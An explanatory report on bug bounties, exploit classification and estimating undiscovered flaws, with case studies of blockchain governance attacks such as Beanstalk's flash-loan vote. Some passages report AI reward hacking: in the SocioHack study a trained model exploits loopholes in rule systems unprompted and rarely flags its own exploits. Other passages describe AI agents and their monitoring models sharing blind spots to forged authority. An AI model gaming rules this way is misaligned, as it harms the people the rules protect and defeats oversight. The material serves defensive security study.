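A second AI model can provide the check because it can read documents and judge unusual cases, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an attack fools an agent 5% of the time. If the second model misses 5% of those cases, the attack gets through 0.25% of the time. If whatever fooled the agent also fools the second model half the time, the attack gets through 2.5% of the time, ten times as often. Seymour's approval of the forged minutes and the 44% to 81% transfer rates suggest that the higher figure may be closer.

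None of these checks would have helped the people whom Twitter's cropper left out, because each crop was an ordinary one and involved no forged authority or forbidden action. The bias became visible only when somebody thought to check a particular group and compared many results for it.

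## Using exploits to map the strategies a design left out

In Gray Swan's 2026 contest, one person submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks. Repairing such attacks one at a time takes a lot of work and teaches an organiser little about the design. It is more useful to ask why the designers' formal model left out the move. The answers form a list of omitted strategies, which helps organisers decide where to look for the next exploit. Counting how often each strategy turns up also gives a rough idea of how many have not yet been found.

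### What to record

Each exploit needs four entries: the actor, the move, the property that the move broke, and the assumption that kept the move out of the model. For four of the exploits described earlier, the entries might be:

| Exploit | Actor | Move | Property broken | Assumption that excluded the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's ballot server | Anyone able to upload a ballot | Putting an instruction in the file's name | Nobody can change a stored vote | Text from users can't give orders |
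| Swiss Post's shuffle proof | A dishonest mixer | Keeping the exponent behind its public numbers | Auditors can detect any altered vote | Nobody knows the trapdoor |
| Lido's rage quit | Anyone, once a rage quit has begun | Starting the extension again | Objectors can leave, and decisions then resume | The extension starts only once |
| The newsroom shop | A customer | Presenting forged board minutes | Only the owners decide what the shop charges | Text from users can't give orders |

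The actor is whoever could make the move in the real system, so the Washington entry shouldn't list "a team of computer scientists" as the actor. The property should come from the published rules. If no published property covers the harm, the organiser has found a gap in the rules as well as in the system.

The assumption is the hardest entry to fill in. One check is to ask whether the exploit would still have worked if the assumption had been true. Washington's officials also assumed that they would notice an intruder. If they had been right, the Michigan team could still have replaced the ballots, but the attack would not have lasted long. That false assumption explains why the attack lasted, so it belongs in a separate row.

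The idea is old. *Software vulnerability analysis*, a Purdue University dissertation, classified flaws by what programmers had assumed about their programs' environment.

### Grouping by the assumption that failed

The attack on the ballot server used a quirk of a command interpreter, and the attack on the shop used a convincing PDF. An organiser who classified them by technique, as "command injection" and "forged documents", would have no reason to connect them. Classifying them by the assumption they both exploited gives the organiser a reason to look for every other place where a user's text reaches something that acts on it.

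Two attacks on blockchain organisations show how the grouping changes the repair. *SoK*, a survey of such attacks (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), describes both. In April 2022 an attacker used a flash loan of about $1 billion to gain two-thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, a currency project, and immediately passed a proposal through an emergency procedure, causing about $182 million in damage. In November 2023 another attacker spent ten hours buying voting tokens in Indexed Finance, proposed to take control of its assets, voted in favour, and sold the tokens before voting closed. Other members narrowly defeated the proposal.

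Both attackers broke the assumption that people who vote have a lasting stake in the result. Many organisations now impose a delay between a proposal and the vote, which stops flash loans because the borrower has to repay at once, but doesn't stop someone who buys tokens, votes and then sells them. Locking voters' tokens until the decision takes effect would deal with both attacks, although a voter could still use derivatives to insure against a fall in the token's price.

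A single exploit can also break several assumptions. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines a July 2024 attack on the lending service Compound. The attackers gathered more than 680,000 voting tokens, about twice as many as members of Compound's forum suspected. Two of their proposals had already failed, so opponents probably expected the third to fail too. But 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

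Compound had relied on nobody being able to buy that many votes, on opponents having time to respond, and on members continuing to vote against proposals they disliked. Nobody had the power to cancel the result. Each of these weaknesses needs its own row, because fixing any one might have been enough. For example, some organisations extend the vote if turnout reaches the required minimum late, and Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day of voting.

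An attack on one organisation can also help researchers find weaknesses in others. Pahari and colleagues checked 48 blockchain organisations for the weaknesses behind the Compound attack. Only four had rules against last-minute voting, and 15 had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal. Seven, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, had every weakness the attackers exploited. The researchers chose their sample in May 2024, so some may have changed their rules since.

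Grouping exploits by method can also show what nobody has been paid to check. Feichtinger and colleagues sorted 28 real incidents this way and found them spread fairly evenly across bribery, control of tokens, mistakes by people using the software, and flaws in code, but audits dealt mostly with code. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a proposal at Fei, another blockchain organisation, that looked like a routine exchange of assets with a partner voters had approved before. The attached code would have given an attacker control of the organisation. The design wrongly assumed that voters know what they are approving, so an auditor could check the voting contract and find no flaw.

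Repairs that block only the demonstrated technique tend not to last. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) counted zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a repair, and found that a quarter were closely related to flaws that were already public. Stone (2022) found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022 were variants of previously patched flaws. For the whole year the figure was 17 of 41, according to Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild*. These flaws were mostly in products such as browsers and phones, but an organisation makes the same kind of repair when it bans flash loans and still lets people rent their votes.

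### Changing the model, writing a test or accepting the risk

Once an organiser knows which assumption failed, the most thorough response is to add the exploit to the formal model as a possible move and check which conclusions still hold. In the Swiss case, the new model would include a mixer that keeps its secret exponent, and the security proof would no longer hold.

Adding a strategy to a model often means adding an actor too. After the attack, Compound's voters gave someone the power to veto proposals. Pahari and colleagues provide good evidence for such a veto. They count ten attempts to take over an organisation by acquiring tokens, and five failed, each time because a trusted party could block the proposal. But at Yuan Finance, the veto holder did not use the power and the attack succeeded, and at Venus, a veto overrode a proposal that had a majority of the votes. The new model should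 therefore include a veto holder who fails to act and one who abuses the power.

A test takes less work and suits flaws in code. It should check the property the exploit violated as well as the specific move the hunter reported. For Lido, checking that the extension stays within a set limit would also catch ways of prolonging it that the hunter did not report.

The organiser may also accept the risk, but should then publish that decision, along with the worst loss it expects and who would bear it. Swiss Post's trust assumptions are a good example, because anyone can read them and decide whether they are acceptable. Excluding the risk from a bounty's scope is not enough, because the exclusion is a notice to hunters that they won't be paid, and voters or depositors still need to be told that they bear the risk.

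### Estimating how many classes are missing

Suppose an organiser has sorted 60 valid reports into 14 classes, one for each failed assumption. Six classes contain one report each, three contain two each, and the other five contain the remaining 48.

The chance that the next report will show a new class is roughly the number of classes seen once divided by the number of reports:

6 / 60 = 10%

This is the Good–Turing estimate. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while working on German naval codes in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. If one of the 60 reports is removed at random, its class will be missing from the other 59 only if that class turned up once. That is true of six of the 60 reports, so the next report should have about a one-in-ten chance of belonging to a new class.

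A formula called Chao1 estimates the total number of classes. If S is the number seen so far, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, the total is at least about

S + f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 14 + 36 / 6 = 20

If every class is equally easy to find and turns up λ times on average, the numbers of classes seen never, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second term and dividing by twice the third gives 1, the term for classes never seen. In practice, some classes are harder to find and so more likely to be missing, which means the formula gives a minimum for the number never seen.

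The two results are consistent. If six unseen classes share 10% of future reports, each should appear about once in 60 reports. Classes that rare could have gone unreported so far, but an attacker needs only one of them to succeed.

Chao1 is very sensitive to how the organiser sorts reports into classes. If the organiser reclassifies one report so that seven classes appear once and two appear twice, the estimate rises from 20 to about 26. If the change instead leaves five classes that appear once and four that appear twice, the estimate falls to about 17. Counting every variation of a technique separately would make the estimate useless, because each of the 63 similar attacks in Gray Swan's contest would become a separate class that appears only once.

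### What Böhme found with software tests

Ecologists have formulas for estimating how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies them to fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program millions of random inputs to see what breaks. Each input is like a captured animal, and the path it takes through the code is like the animal's species.

In one example, Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths. Of these paths, 447 had turned up only once and 70 twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about seven in a million. By the Chao1 estimate, the fuzzer had found 77.6% of the paths it could reach. After a day it had found about 150 more, and the estimated share had risen to 97.9%.

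Böhme argues that Good–Turing estimates are much steadier than the obvious alternative, the time since the last discovery, which could change ten-thousandfold within seconds.

The estimated total was less steady. The figures imply a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after a day. By the end of a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had settled at 5,408. The first estimate was too high and the second too low, even though each was based on more than 60 million inputs. An organiser with 60 reports has far less data, so an estimate of "20 classes" is better treated as a reason to keep looking than as a target.

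The estimates also cover only what the same fuzzer could reach from the same starting files. Likewise, an estimate for a bounty would cover only what the same kind of hunters would eventually report under the same rules. If the scope excludes bribery, the six missing classes won't include it, even if bribery is easy.

Another difficulty is that one report can reveal several classes at once. A single report of the Michigan team's work in Washington would have filled several rows. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth test reaches a part of the program that no earlier test had entered. The number of items seen once jumps from four to 1,021, and Good–Turing then gives an impossible probability of 10.21.

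Their remedy is to count the tests that contain at least one item seen once, instead of the items themselves. That example has three such tests, so the estimate is 3%. On real software this reduced the typical error to a fifth. An organiser can easily do the same with reports. If four of the six rare classes came from one report, only three reports contain a rare class, and the estimate falls from 10% to 5%.

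### Comparing two teams

An organiser can also have two teams search the same system without talking to each other. Suppose they find 12 and 10 flaws, with four in common. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws. If it also found a third of all the flaws, the total is

12 × 10 / 4 = 30

The teams have found 18 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain. The Chapman estimate, a version for small samples, adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end. It gives a total of 13 × 11 / 5 − 1, or about 28 flaws.

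Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals there are by marking some and seeing how many of those they catch again. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the method's use in software inspection to Eick and colleagues, who applied it to 13 reviews of planned features. Nobody knew how many defects those plans contained, so the estimates were hard to check, which is a common problem with the method.

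The estimate depends heavily on deciding when two reports describe the same flaw. Counting five matches instead of four lowers it to 24, and counting three raises it to 40. False findings also raise the estimate. If one team's list is complete and only half of the other team's entries are real, the estimate will be double the true number.

A more serious problem is that both teams tend to find whatever is easy. Suppose a system has five easy flaws, each of which a team has an 80% chance of finding, and 95 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. On average each team finds about nine flaws, and between three and four of them are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 22, when there are 100. Choosing teams with different skills helps, provided they both search the whole system. If the organiser tells one to study the cryptography and the other the servers, they will find almost no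 flaws in common and the estimate will be far too high.

The flaws the first team finds also have to stay unfixed until the second team has finished. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes using a code review team and a testing team in this way. It adds that the estimate may be of little use if programmers are changing the code quickly, because they may be adding flaws faster than anyone removes them.

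### Why bounty reports strain these methods

All these formulas treat reports roughly as random draws from a fixed collection, but bounty hunters choose where to look and what to send.

Duplicates cause the most obvious problem. The formulas depend on how often the same class turns up again, but most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a hunter who suspects that somebody else has already reported it may not send a report. If hunters held back 30 of the 48 reports in the five common classes, the organiser would have 30 reports instead of 60, and Good–Turing would give 20% instead of 10%, even though the system was the same. If nobody ever sent a duplicate, every class would turn up only once, so Good–Turing would always give 100% and Chao1 would require dividing by zero.

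Copying has the opposite effect. If one hunter publishes a method and others send in 60 variations, the total rises to 120 reports with no new classes, and the estimate falls to 5%. Hunters who use the same AI tools may have a similar effect even if they never read one another's work.

Hunters also follow rewards, as they did when Google raised its payments for flaws in its most sensitive products. A class that turns up once may therefore be hard to find, or the reward for it may be low. Maillart and colleagues found that hunters have reason to move on after a few finds, so the next 30 reports may come from different people than the first 30.

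Finally, hunters use what they find in one part of a system to decide where to look next. Some fuzzers similarly build new inputs from their most interesting earlier ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for such fuzzers, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. A tester who relied on these estimators might need to search many times longer to reach the level of safety they indicated.

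Some of these errors push the estimate up and others push it down, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. An organiser can reduce them by keeping every duplicate on file with its date, and by asking hunters whether they found the flaw themselves or read about it. It would be better to have invited hunters search an unchanging copy for a few weeks without seeing one another's reports. The organiser could pay a small fixed fee for each independent duplicate, but would have to know who the hunters are, since otherwise one person could report the same flaw from two accounts. Two hired teams will probably give a better estimate of the total number of flaws than a public bounty.

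Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that there is a useful total to estimate. Drawing on the theory of computing, Spring finds no reason to believe that the supply of undiscovered flaws is limited in practice, and recommends quick repairs and systems that can survive an attack. There are probably fewer failed assumptions than flaws, since many flaws can share the same failed assumption, but the number of failed assumptions isn't fixed either. The designers of the first large blockchain organisation could hardly have listed flash loans in 2016, because nobody offered them yet. This objection applies less to Good–Turing than to Chao1, because Good–Turing concerns only the next report.

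### SocioHack

The work described so far relies on people to find exploits. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model search instead, to see whether a model optimising only for its score under a set of rules would find loopholes in them without being asked to.

Their test, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 are based on real rules, such as those on trading by company insiders, airline tickets and drug patents. People had found loopholes in each, and the authorities had later patched them. The researchers removed the patches from the text and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 are invented but realistic, with planted loopholes. The last 20 are the same invented systems moved to imaginary settings such as a magical academy.

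The model, Qwen3-30B, reads the rules, its role and how to earn points, then writes six plans in prose. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, acts as the simulator: it matches each plan to a fixed list of possible actions, works out the consequences from a written description of how the system behaves, and adds up the points. Qwen does not have access to the list or the description.

A plan that breaks a patch gets no reward. Every other plan is rewarded according to its rank among the six in its round, with a bonus for beating the best score so far. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write plans like the successful ones. Each loophole that worked becomes a new written patch, which the model has to obey from then on. Ten rounds produce 60 plans for each rule system.

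The researchers compared this with three searches that used the same number of plans but did not train the model. Recall is the share of the patches in the answer key that match at least one plan. Precision is the share of the discovered strategies that match a patch.

| Search | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, invented rules | Recall, imaginary settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
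| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 91% | 52% | 52% |
| Writing all 60 plans at once | 54% | 84% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 43% | 79% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and varying the best plans | 53% | 79% | 52% | 59% |

On the real rules, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the historical patches, although nobody had told it to look for loopholes. The untrained model rediscovered 54% by writing 60 plans, so training added only about seven percentage points. Four smaller or similar-sized models, trained the same way, rediscovered between 46% and 52%.

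The loopholes in the real rules were also public knowledge, taken from news reports, forums and policy documents, so Qwen may well have read about them before the experiment. The invented systems are a better test of whether it can reason its way to a loophole, and the trained model did worse on them than the untrained one. Liu and colleagues explain that each invented system has its loopholes concentrated in one place, so a longer search gains less. A model trained on the real rules did more than 15 points better on the invented systems than one trained on those systems directly, which suggests that training taught it something general about loopholes.

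One of the model's plans for airline tickets matched nine of the ten patches in the answer key. Its recommendations included buying a ticket to a more distant city and leaving at the stopover, carrying only hand luggage, and not giving a frequent flyer number. That would be a useful checklist for an airline. But a model can get high recall by putting many well-known tricks into one plan, and an experienced traveller could probably have written the same list.

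### How patches changed the search

Liu and colleagues extended five of the runs from ten rounds to 100. The highest scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding loopholes, including 65 in the airline rules and 64 in the drug patent rules. Its later plans often sounded more compliant but used the same mechanisms as earlier ones, because many patches banned the visible form of an exploit without fixing its cause.

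This is the same problem that Project Zero found in browsers, and it is good evidence for grouping exploits by failed assumption. The patches did have some effect, however. In four of the five runs, none of the model's plans passed the checks in the last round. One round is a small sample, but it suggests that dozens of narrow patches can eventually make a loophole hard to use. They also add dozens of clauses to the rulebook.

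Multiplying every penalty by 20 made the model take longer to find its first loophole, but it still found most of the historical ones. That makes sense if a loophole is a way to gain without triggering the penalty.

The model was also poor at identifying its own exploits. When the researchers asked whether its strategies were exploitative, it flagged only 37% of them. It often refused when they told it to "hack this system", but almost never when they asked for a high score. An organiser who uses a model this way will probably find more exploits by giving it a goal than by asking it for loopholes.

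### AI models as simulator and judge

Gemini 3 Flash simulated the consequences, wrote the patches and checked which strategies matched the answer key, so a flaw in that one model could affect the whole experiment. Claudius and its AI chief executive similarly shared blind spots.

To check some of this, the researchers had two people examine 100 pairs of strategies and patches and decide whether each pair concerned the same loophole. The two agreed on only 83 pairs, and a third person settled the rest. The AI judge matched the final human verdict on 93 pairs. Its errors included counting the removal of pre-ticked consent boxes as exploiting a loophole, when the patch required that removal. Because the two people disagreed on 17 pairs, sorting exploits by hand is best done by at least two people who work separately and then compare their answers.

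Other reviewers checked how the simulator had translated 64 plans into actions, with two reviewers for each plan. They accepted the translation in 90% of their judgements. Where the simulator had recorded at least one action, both reviewers accepted the translation 74% of the time. This is decent, but it means the model was sometimes trained on rewards for actions that were not in its plan.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model was simply learning to tailor its plans to the simulator. They showed it pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 54% of the time, little better than guessing, so it probably wasn't tailoring them deliberately. The test doesn't show that the simulated consequences are realistic, and the researchers treat their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real damage.

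### What such a search can add to human hunters

A model can search a rule for exploits before the rule takes effect, when its wording is easy to change, and again after each repair. It has no reason to hold back a discovery for a better reward, and it produces duplicates freely, so its plans suit the counting methods better than bounty reports do. An organiser could run the model on a draft, group the plans by the assumption each one breaks, and have hunters or lawyers check the most plausible ones. Liu and colleagues insist on expert review. About 13% of the distinct strategies their model found in the real rules matched no known patch, and these may include nonsense as well as new loopholes.

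Searching the text of a system's rules can't reveal that its software doesn't follow them, as happened with Lido. AI tools can find such errors by reading the code instead, as curl's maintainers know.

The more important limit is the simulator's list of actions. A plan earns points only through actions on that list, so a move that the simulator's author did not think of earns nothing, and training steers the model away from it. The reviewers who checked the simulator judged its readings against the same list, so they would not have noticed a missing action. The simulator is itself a formal model, and its author can leave out the same moves as the designers of the real system.

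For the same reason, an organiser should not treat a model as a fully independent second team. If it was trained on the same published exploits that the hunters learned from, their findings will overlap more than chance would suggest, and the estimate of what remains to be found will be too low.

Hunters are most valuable for finding moves that aren't on the list. They can phone the help desk, rent votes from a stranger or notice that proposals go unread in August. An organiser can use hunters alongside the simulator by saving every plan or report that it can't translate, paying hunters to find out whether each one would work, and adding the successful moves to the list before the next search.

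## What few or no findings prove

Hunters found no vulnerabilities in Lido's repaired contracts, and Swiss Post paid for only one report in its 2025 intrusion test. Few or no findings could mean that the system is sound, or that nobody capable looked hard at it. The more likely the search was to find a serious flaw if one existed, the more the result should reassure an organiser.

Suppose an organiser thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a particular flaw. If the search had an 80% chance of finding it, finding nothing lowers the probability to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. If the search had only a 10% chance, the probability falls only to 47%. The organiser sees the same empty list in both cases, so it needs other evidence of how likely the search was to find the flaw.

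### The dispute over hacking contests

After the Washington trial, Schneier (2010), in *Hacking Trial Breaks D.C. Internet Voting System*, objected that people would read too much into a contest in which every attack failed. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but when none succeeds, we still don't know who tried, what they tried, how long they spent, or whether somebody cleverer and more persistent would have got in.

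Few people besides the Michigan team tried to break into Washington's voting system, so without that team officials could have announced that the public had attacked it and failed.

The usual reply is that a test looks for weaknesses and can't prove that there are none. Readers made this argument under Schneier's post, and one quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence. Another pointed out that a hired team has the same problem. The client knows who tested the system and for how long, but a better attacker might still succeed. The auditor ChainSecurity also warns in *Yield Basis*, a 2026 audit report, that audits have a time limit and "cannot uncover all vulnerabilities".

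The reply is correct, but organisers don't always describe their results that way. Swiss Post announced its July 2026 results under the title "Hacker test passed". Schneier's objection is therefore a good one, but it applies more to the announcements than to the contests. An organiser can also find out much of what Schneier says we don't know, namely who tried, what they tried and for how long.

### Counting failed attempts

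The simplest way to put a number on silence is to count failures. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failures, the upper limit on the success rate is 1%, because at any higher rate, 300 attempts would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

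If n attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. Even a low limit gives limited reassurance when an attacker needs only one success, because if the true rate is at the limit, another n attempts have a 95% chance of producing a break. Freysa's agent had turned down 481 messages, which gives an upper limit of 0.6%, when the sender of the next message won the whole prize pool. An organiser would need about 6,000 failures without a success to be 95% confident that 100 further attempts have less than a 5% chance of producing a break.

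The attempts are rarely independent either. Suppose the 300 failures came from ten methods, each tried in 30 slightly different wordings, and the wording made no difference. The organiser has then seen only ten independent attempts, and the upper limit is 26%.

Attackers also learn from failing. Someone who has used 300 messages to work out how a filter reacts has a better chance with message 301 than with the first, but the formula assumes the same chance for both.

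An exploit against ordinary software tends to work every time or not at all, so repeating an attempt adds no evidence. It makes more sense to count hunters, and the limit then applies to the share of similar people who would succeed with similar effort. Swiss Post recorded 2,600 internet addresses in its 2025 test, which would put the limit at 3/2,600, or about 0.1%. But some of those addresses may belong to people who looked at one page and left, and the limit doesn't apply to a hostile government that could work on an attack for a year.

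### A reward that nobody claims

Security can also be measured in money. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. The owner offers a fixed reward for every new flaw, repairs each one, and continues until the reports stop. Anyone who could find a flaw for less than the reward would already have done so, so the cost to break must be at least the reward.

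If a hunter claims a $10,000 reward for a flaw, a criminal could presumably have bought the flaw for the same price, so the cost to break the system was at most $10,000. Schechter's example of an unclaimed reward is the security company RSA's offer of up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys used by its encryption system. The offer may have helped persuade other companies to adopt the system.

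Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, imagines a company whose reward starts at $250 and rises by about a dollar an hour. After 32 days without a claim, the reward has reached $1,018, and the company tells the trade press. This is good advertising, but the unclaimed reward shows the minimum cost of finding a bug only if several assumptions about bug hunters hold.

An unclaimed reward puts a floor under the cost of finding a flaw only if hunters know about the offer, think it worth the trouble of learning the system and trust the organiser. Suppose a hunter has a 10% chance of finding a flaw after $4,000 of work, so that a flaw costs her $40,000 on average. An $80,000 reward should attract her. But if she expects the organiser to reject or downgrade most valid reports and pay her only 40% of the time, her average return is 0.1 × 0.4 × $80,000, or $3,200. That is less than the $4,000 the work costs,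 so she stays away, and the reward goes unclaimed even though the flaw costs half as much to find as the supposed floor. Ozment proposes that an independent party verify and grade the reports and hold the prize money.

For a lack of findings to be evidence of security, hunters must also have no better-paying buyer. Ozment adds that a hunter can report a flaw, collect the reward, and then sell the flaw to criminals before the repair is ready. Withholding part of the reward until then would discourage this only if that part is worth more than the sale.

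Even when hunters behave as Schechter assumes, the floor covers only the attacks that the organiser will pay for, while the cost to break depends on the cheapest attack of any kind. For an organisation that votes with tokens, one such attack is simply to buy a majority. In November 2019 all the voting tokens of DigixDAO, a gold-trading project, were worth about $29 million, and its treasury held about $69 million, according to Dotcom, in *Common Vulnerabilities*. At that price half the tokens would have cost under $15 million, although a large buyer would have pushed the price up. No unclaimed bounty for coding errors could have raised that figure. (The holders eventually voted to close Digix and share out the treasury, which Feichtinger and colleagues don't count as an attack because everyone got a share.)

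An attacker may also be able to reuse an exploit. Schechter suggests that a system costing $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, but not if the attacker can spread that cost over ten or more thefts.

### Planting flaws to check the search

An organiser can measure effort more directly by adding some flaws to a test copy and seeing how many the hunters find. If they find seven of ten planted flaws, their success rate is 70%. If they also find 14 real ones, and the real ones are just as hard to find, the total number of real flaws is about

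14 / 0.7 = 20

so about six remain. This resembles the estimates from two teams' overlapping findings, with the organiser's list in place of the first team's.

Planting ten flaws gives only a rough estimate of how many real flaws there are. Finding seven of them gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 35% to 93%, and that uncertainty alone puts the total anywhere between 15 and 40. Finding 70 out of 100 would narrow the range to between 18 and 23, but writing 100 believable flaws is a lot of work.

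Planting flaws is most useful when hunters find nothing real. If they find seven of ten planted flaws, and real flaws are equally hard to find, they would miss a single real flaw 30% of the time. They would miss both of two real flaws 9% of the time and all of three about 3% of the time, if they find each one independently. So three or more real flaws of similar difficulty are unlikely, though one is still quite possible. If the hunters missed all ten planted flaws, their failure to find a real one would be almost no evidence that none exist.

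Planted and real flaws are rarely equally hard to find. If real flaws are half as likely to be found as planted ones, 14 findings imply a total of 40. Real flaws can also be easier to find. In the SocioHack experiment, the AI model found a smaller share of the planted loopholes than of the historical ones. The worst problem is that organisers can plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of, so a team that has never considered borrowed votes will not plant a flaw that involves them.

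Planting flaws works better on code that the organiser has not yet published. Where the original is public, as it is for Lido and Swiss Post, a hunter can compare it with the test copy and pick out the additions in minutes. The rules should state that some flaws are planted and that finding one earns the normal reward, or hunters will feel cheated. Ozment also worries that a dishonest organiser could plant flaws and have a friend "discover" them, to reset a rising reward or use up the prize money. Giving an independent party a list of the planted flaws beforehand would make this harder, and that party can also check that the organiser removes them all before launch.

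### How Beanstalk lost its deposits

The theft from Beanstalk in April 2022 shows that a lack of findings can mean little. Beanstalk issued a currency called the Bean, which it tried to keep at one dollar without backing it with other assets. People deposited Beans and certain other tokens in a store called the Silo and received voting power in return.

A successful Beanstalk proposal could run almost any code, with full control over the deposits. The founders explained at a town hall that the first version of the system hadn't worked, and they could not predict what they would need to change. Ordinary proposals took effect only after voting closed, but an emergency procedure could carry out a proposal after 24 hours if two-thirds of the votes supported it.

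The attacker first deposited about 212,000 Beans, because making a proposal required 0.1% of the voting power. On 16 April the attacker submitted two proposals, BIP-18 and BIP-19. One would send $250,000 worth of Beans to Ukraine's official donation address, and the other would send the deposits to the attacker. The founders had never seen a proposal that their team didn't know about. They found it strange, but both proposals looked like the same donation, submitted twice by mistake.

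A day later the attacker carried out the rest in a single transaction, which gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, reconstructs step by step:

1. Borrow about $1 billion in dollar-linked currencies through a flash loan, plus about $44 million in Beans and another currency.
2. Exchange the money for tokens that the Silo accepted, and deposit them.
3. Call the emergency procedure. The new deposits counted automatically as votes for the attacker's own proposal, which passed and handed over everything in the Silo.
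4. Exchange enough of the proceeds to repay the loan with its fee, and keep the rest.

The founders put the attacker's share of the votes at 67%, while *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) puts it at 80%, and either share was enough. The ordinary procedure would have stopped the attack, because nobody could vote after the close and a flash loan can't stay open until then.

*Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) gives the figure that most reports used. That figure includes the value of Beans, which soon became almost worthless. The attacker got away with about $77 million in other currencies.

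Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* points out that every check in the emergency procedure worked as written. The proposal was active, was a day old and had two-thirds of the votes. But the contract counted all the deposits in the Silo at that instant, including those withdrawn moments later.

### Whether anyone had been looking

Beanstalk had no bounty programme before the theft, although the founders said they had been considering one. The absence of paid reports therefore proved nothing about its security.

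On 2 April, 15 days before the theft, Beanstalk Farms announced in *Omniscia Audit of Beanstalk Completed* (2022) that Omniscia had made 76 findings and that Beanstalk had dealt with all of them. Omniscia (2022) graded four as major, six as medium and the rest as minor or informational, and concluded that "no outstanding issues remain within the codebase". But the audit covered the code only up to BIP-7, and the attacker's proposals were BIP-18 and BIP-19.

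Omniscia and Beanstalk's founders disagreed about whether the audit should have caught the problem. Omniscia said Beanstalk had introduced the exploited code after the audit. The founders replied that the emergency procedure had existed since launch and was in the version Omniscia checked, and that only some of the tokens the attacker deposited were added later. Both could be right, since the attack used both the old procedure and the newer tokens. Even so, an auditor who saw only the old procedure could have asked whether somebody might borrow two-thirds of the votes.

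Some of Beanstalk's users had asked almost exactly that. The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million* quotes a message from 12 February warning that the rules did not account for flash-loan attacks on governance. The founders' account replied that manipulation was no concern until people could trade the voting token itself. That was the false assumption, because anyone could get votes by depositing already-traded tokens. On 12 April another user asked why flash loans were not a danger, and a founder discussed only price manipulation in response.

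TechTarget's *Cryptocurrency theft leaves Beanstalk Farms future in doubt* reports that Benjamin Weintraub, one of Beanstalk's founders, later confirmed that they had looked at the warning and seen nothing to be scared of. He also said that the fix was not technically hard. A bounty would at least have given the person who raised the problem a reason to prove it. gmhacker.eth later demonstrated a simplified version of the attack on a local fork, using 257 lines of code and making a simulated profit of about $42 million.

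The attack also shows a weakness in the unclaimed-reward argument, which is that an attacker can make far more from an exploit than from the reward. Apart from the loan, which was repaid from the proceeds, the attacker seems to have needed only about $212,000 in Beans. After the theft, Beanstalk offered to let the attacker keep 10% as a "Whitehat bounty" for returning the other 90%. That 10% would have been nearly $8 million, about seven times the top reward in the bounty programme Beanstalk opened that October.

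It isn't clear that the new bounty would have paid for the same attack. Immunefi's *Beanstalk* (2022) offers up to $1.1 million and treats theft of users' funds as critical, but it keeps the platform's default exclusion of basic governance attacks. It mentions flash loans only in an exception to a separate exclusion, which covers false price data. Beanstalk had by then replaced its voting contract with an account that several people controlled jointly, so the gap mattered less than it would for an organisation that still counted votes in code. A participant in *Scope Bug Bounty Rules*, a discussion on OpenZeppelin's forum, objects to the same exclusion and wants to pay people to study such attacks.

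Later searches of Beanstalk found many flaws. Trail of Bits' *Beanstalk* (2022) lists 13 issues from eight weeks of work, three of them high severity. Bounty hunters then reported two critical flaws, according to Goverland, although some of the code may have been added after the Trail of Bits review.

### Findings and thefts compared

Real thefts offer another check on a quiet programme. Dotcom describes several attacks through governance rules, and it is worth asking whether a bounty with Immunefi's recommended exclusions would have paid for a warning:

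| Target | What the attacker did | Amount | Would the bounty have covered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk, 2022 | Borrowed two-thirds of the votes | $77 million | Arguable |
| Tornado Cash, 2023 | Swapped a proposal's code after voters had approved it | about $1 million | Probably |
| Sonne Finance, 2024 | Carried out part of an approved proposal but left out the step that made it safe | $20 million | Probably |
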